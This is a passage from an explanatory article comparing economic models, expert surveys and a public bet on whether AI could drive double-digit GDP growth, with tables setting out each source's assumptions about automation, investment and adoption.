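GATE and Anthropic's extreme scenario give similar growth while people still do much of the work. Korinek and colleagues get 15% growth when AI can affect half of labour's tasks, and Potlogea and Ho get 12% at 40%, with frictions included. The results differ greatly later, when GATE goes on to full automation of physical as well as cognitive work, without modelling the robots this would require or the time firms take to adopt new technology. Full automation in GATE means that AI can do every task, not that it already does.

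GATE also requires huge investment. The optimal amount for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, and accounting for investors' doubts and the value that AI companies can't capture lowered this only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They couldn't fully explain the difference and took it partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But a model that is off by a factor of 50 on spending is unlikely to be right about timing. With its default settings, GATE predicted 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They conclude that it's unreasonable to be almost certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

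### What economists and forecasters predict

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. Everyone forecast the American economy under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

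| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | All things considered, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

None of these medians is close to double digits, and forecasts vary more within each group than between groups. In the economists' pooled individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 1.2% to 6.4% for 2025–2029. For AI experts, the upper end reached 10%, the cap the researchers set for that calculation, and some experts had forecast much more.

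The early forecasts are less conservative than they look, because they are five-year averages and the rapid scenario only has to arrive by the end of 2030. If growth stayed near 2% until 2027, an average of 3.3% would require a little over 5% in each of the last two years. On the same measure, Anthropic's extreme scenario averages about 7.9% and its substantial scenario about 3.7%. Economists who imagine AI surpassing people at most tasks therefore forecast slightly less growth than Korinek and colleagues get when firms use AI for only 12% of labour's tasks.

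Slow adoption probably explains much of this gap. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or problems with integration could delay the use of AI, and economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure as reasons for caution. The scenario's definition may also matter, because an ability counted as achieved once AI could match people on cost and reliability, and a firm that switches to AI at equal cost saves nothing at first.

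The forecasts for the 2040s are harder to explain by delay. If growth under the rapid scenario stayed near 3.5% between 2030 and 2049, output in 2050 would be only about 1.4 times what it would be with 2% growth. In the three-group example, automating cognitive work alone multiplied output by 2.7 at σ = 0.3, once workers and capital had moved. Economists seem to expect some mixture of very slow adoption, permanent human tasks and low σ, but the survey did not ask them for a value of σ or ask which tasks they expected to stay human.

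Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts a claim they tested, made by the economist Tom Cunningham, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. The results call for some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey. Respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, although reweighting them to match had little effect.

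Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but didn't ask about GDP directly. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above its path without AI and growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. The public in the other survey forecast average growth of only 2.4% for 2025–2029. The surveys used different people and dates, but the gap may mean that many people expect a lot from AI without having worked out what it would mean for growth.

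### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas argued that growth above 10% a year was extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They don't doubt the technology, and in fact think that an explosion in what AI can do has already begun. Nor do they think that economic theory rules out fast growth, since even a textbook model produces it if capital replaces labour quickly enough. They list five assumptions that would all have to hold in practice:

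1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, even though they also want human services, scarce materials and work too messy to automate.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI takes over research, and technology then improves explosively.

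In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Owners of capital and firms that invest would therefore have to buy almost all the extra output, and demand might fall short. If unemployed workers cut their spending and firms respond by cancelling data centres, sales fall further and more people lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model. But in their scenario firms invest more than the extra output is worth, so the economy would run short of savings before it ran short of buyers. Weak demand would be a greater danger if investors lost confidence while unemployment was already rising.

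The five conditions are not independent, because very capable AI would make both fast automation and automated research more likely. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can therefore make growth above 10% look too unlikely. For example, if each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 17%. Growth above 10% may also not need all five. GATE produces it without any growth in general productivity, and in Anthropic's extreme scenario new ideas add less than 1% to output. However, Anthropic thinks that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so automated research could still be needed to make automation fast.

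Moll and Imas consider 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast. They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%. After 15 years, their baseline would make output 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as it would be with 2% growth. In the three-group example with σ = 0.3, output was 1.48 times as large once displaced workers had moved but before capital had grown. Their baseline is therefore consistent with AI taking over all cognitive work in 15 years if investment lags well behind.

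Moll has also bet on his view, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against $50,000 from two others. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side would lose even if the economy grew 10% a year for seven years and nearly doubled. The extreme scenario would narrowly meet the condition in 2030. The odds are four to one, so the bet favours MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

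### The assumptions side by side

The two models use almost the same σ, so σ cannot explain why only one of them leads to explosive growth. The difference comes from how much work stays human and how much people invest. Neither the surveyed economists nor Moll and Imas give a value for σ, and their lower figures reflect doubts about adoption, spending and investment. The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which set σ at 0.3, depend mainly on the speed of automation.

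| | Growth per year | σ | Work left to people | Workers and capital | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 | 0.5 | Physical work and about half of cognitive work | Workers move slowly, and capital grows quickly | Adds little beyond the assumed gains in AI |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | Over 20% at 30% of tasks automated, over 30% at 50–70% | About 0.6 | None in the end | Workers can move, and AI investment starts at 24% of world output | Improves AI but not general productivity |
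| Potlogea and Ho, with frictions | 12% at 40% of tasks automated, explosive around full automation | About 0.6 | None in the end | Workers never move, and investors are more cautious | AI companies capture only part of its value |
| Karger and colleagues, economists under rapid progress | 3.3% in 2025–2029, 3.5% in 2045–2049 | Not stated | Not stated, though AI surpasses people at most tasks | Slow adoption and possible shortages of infrastructure | AI can do research on its own |
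| Moll and Imas | 4–5% for 10–15 years | Not stated | Messy jobs and services where people want a human | Firms may not find buyers or invest enough | Explosive progress in technology is unlikely |
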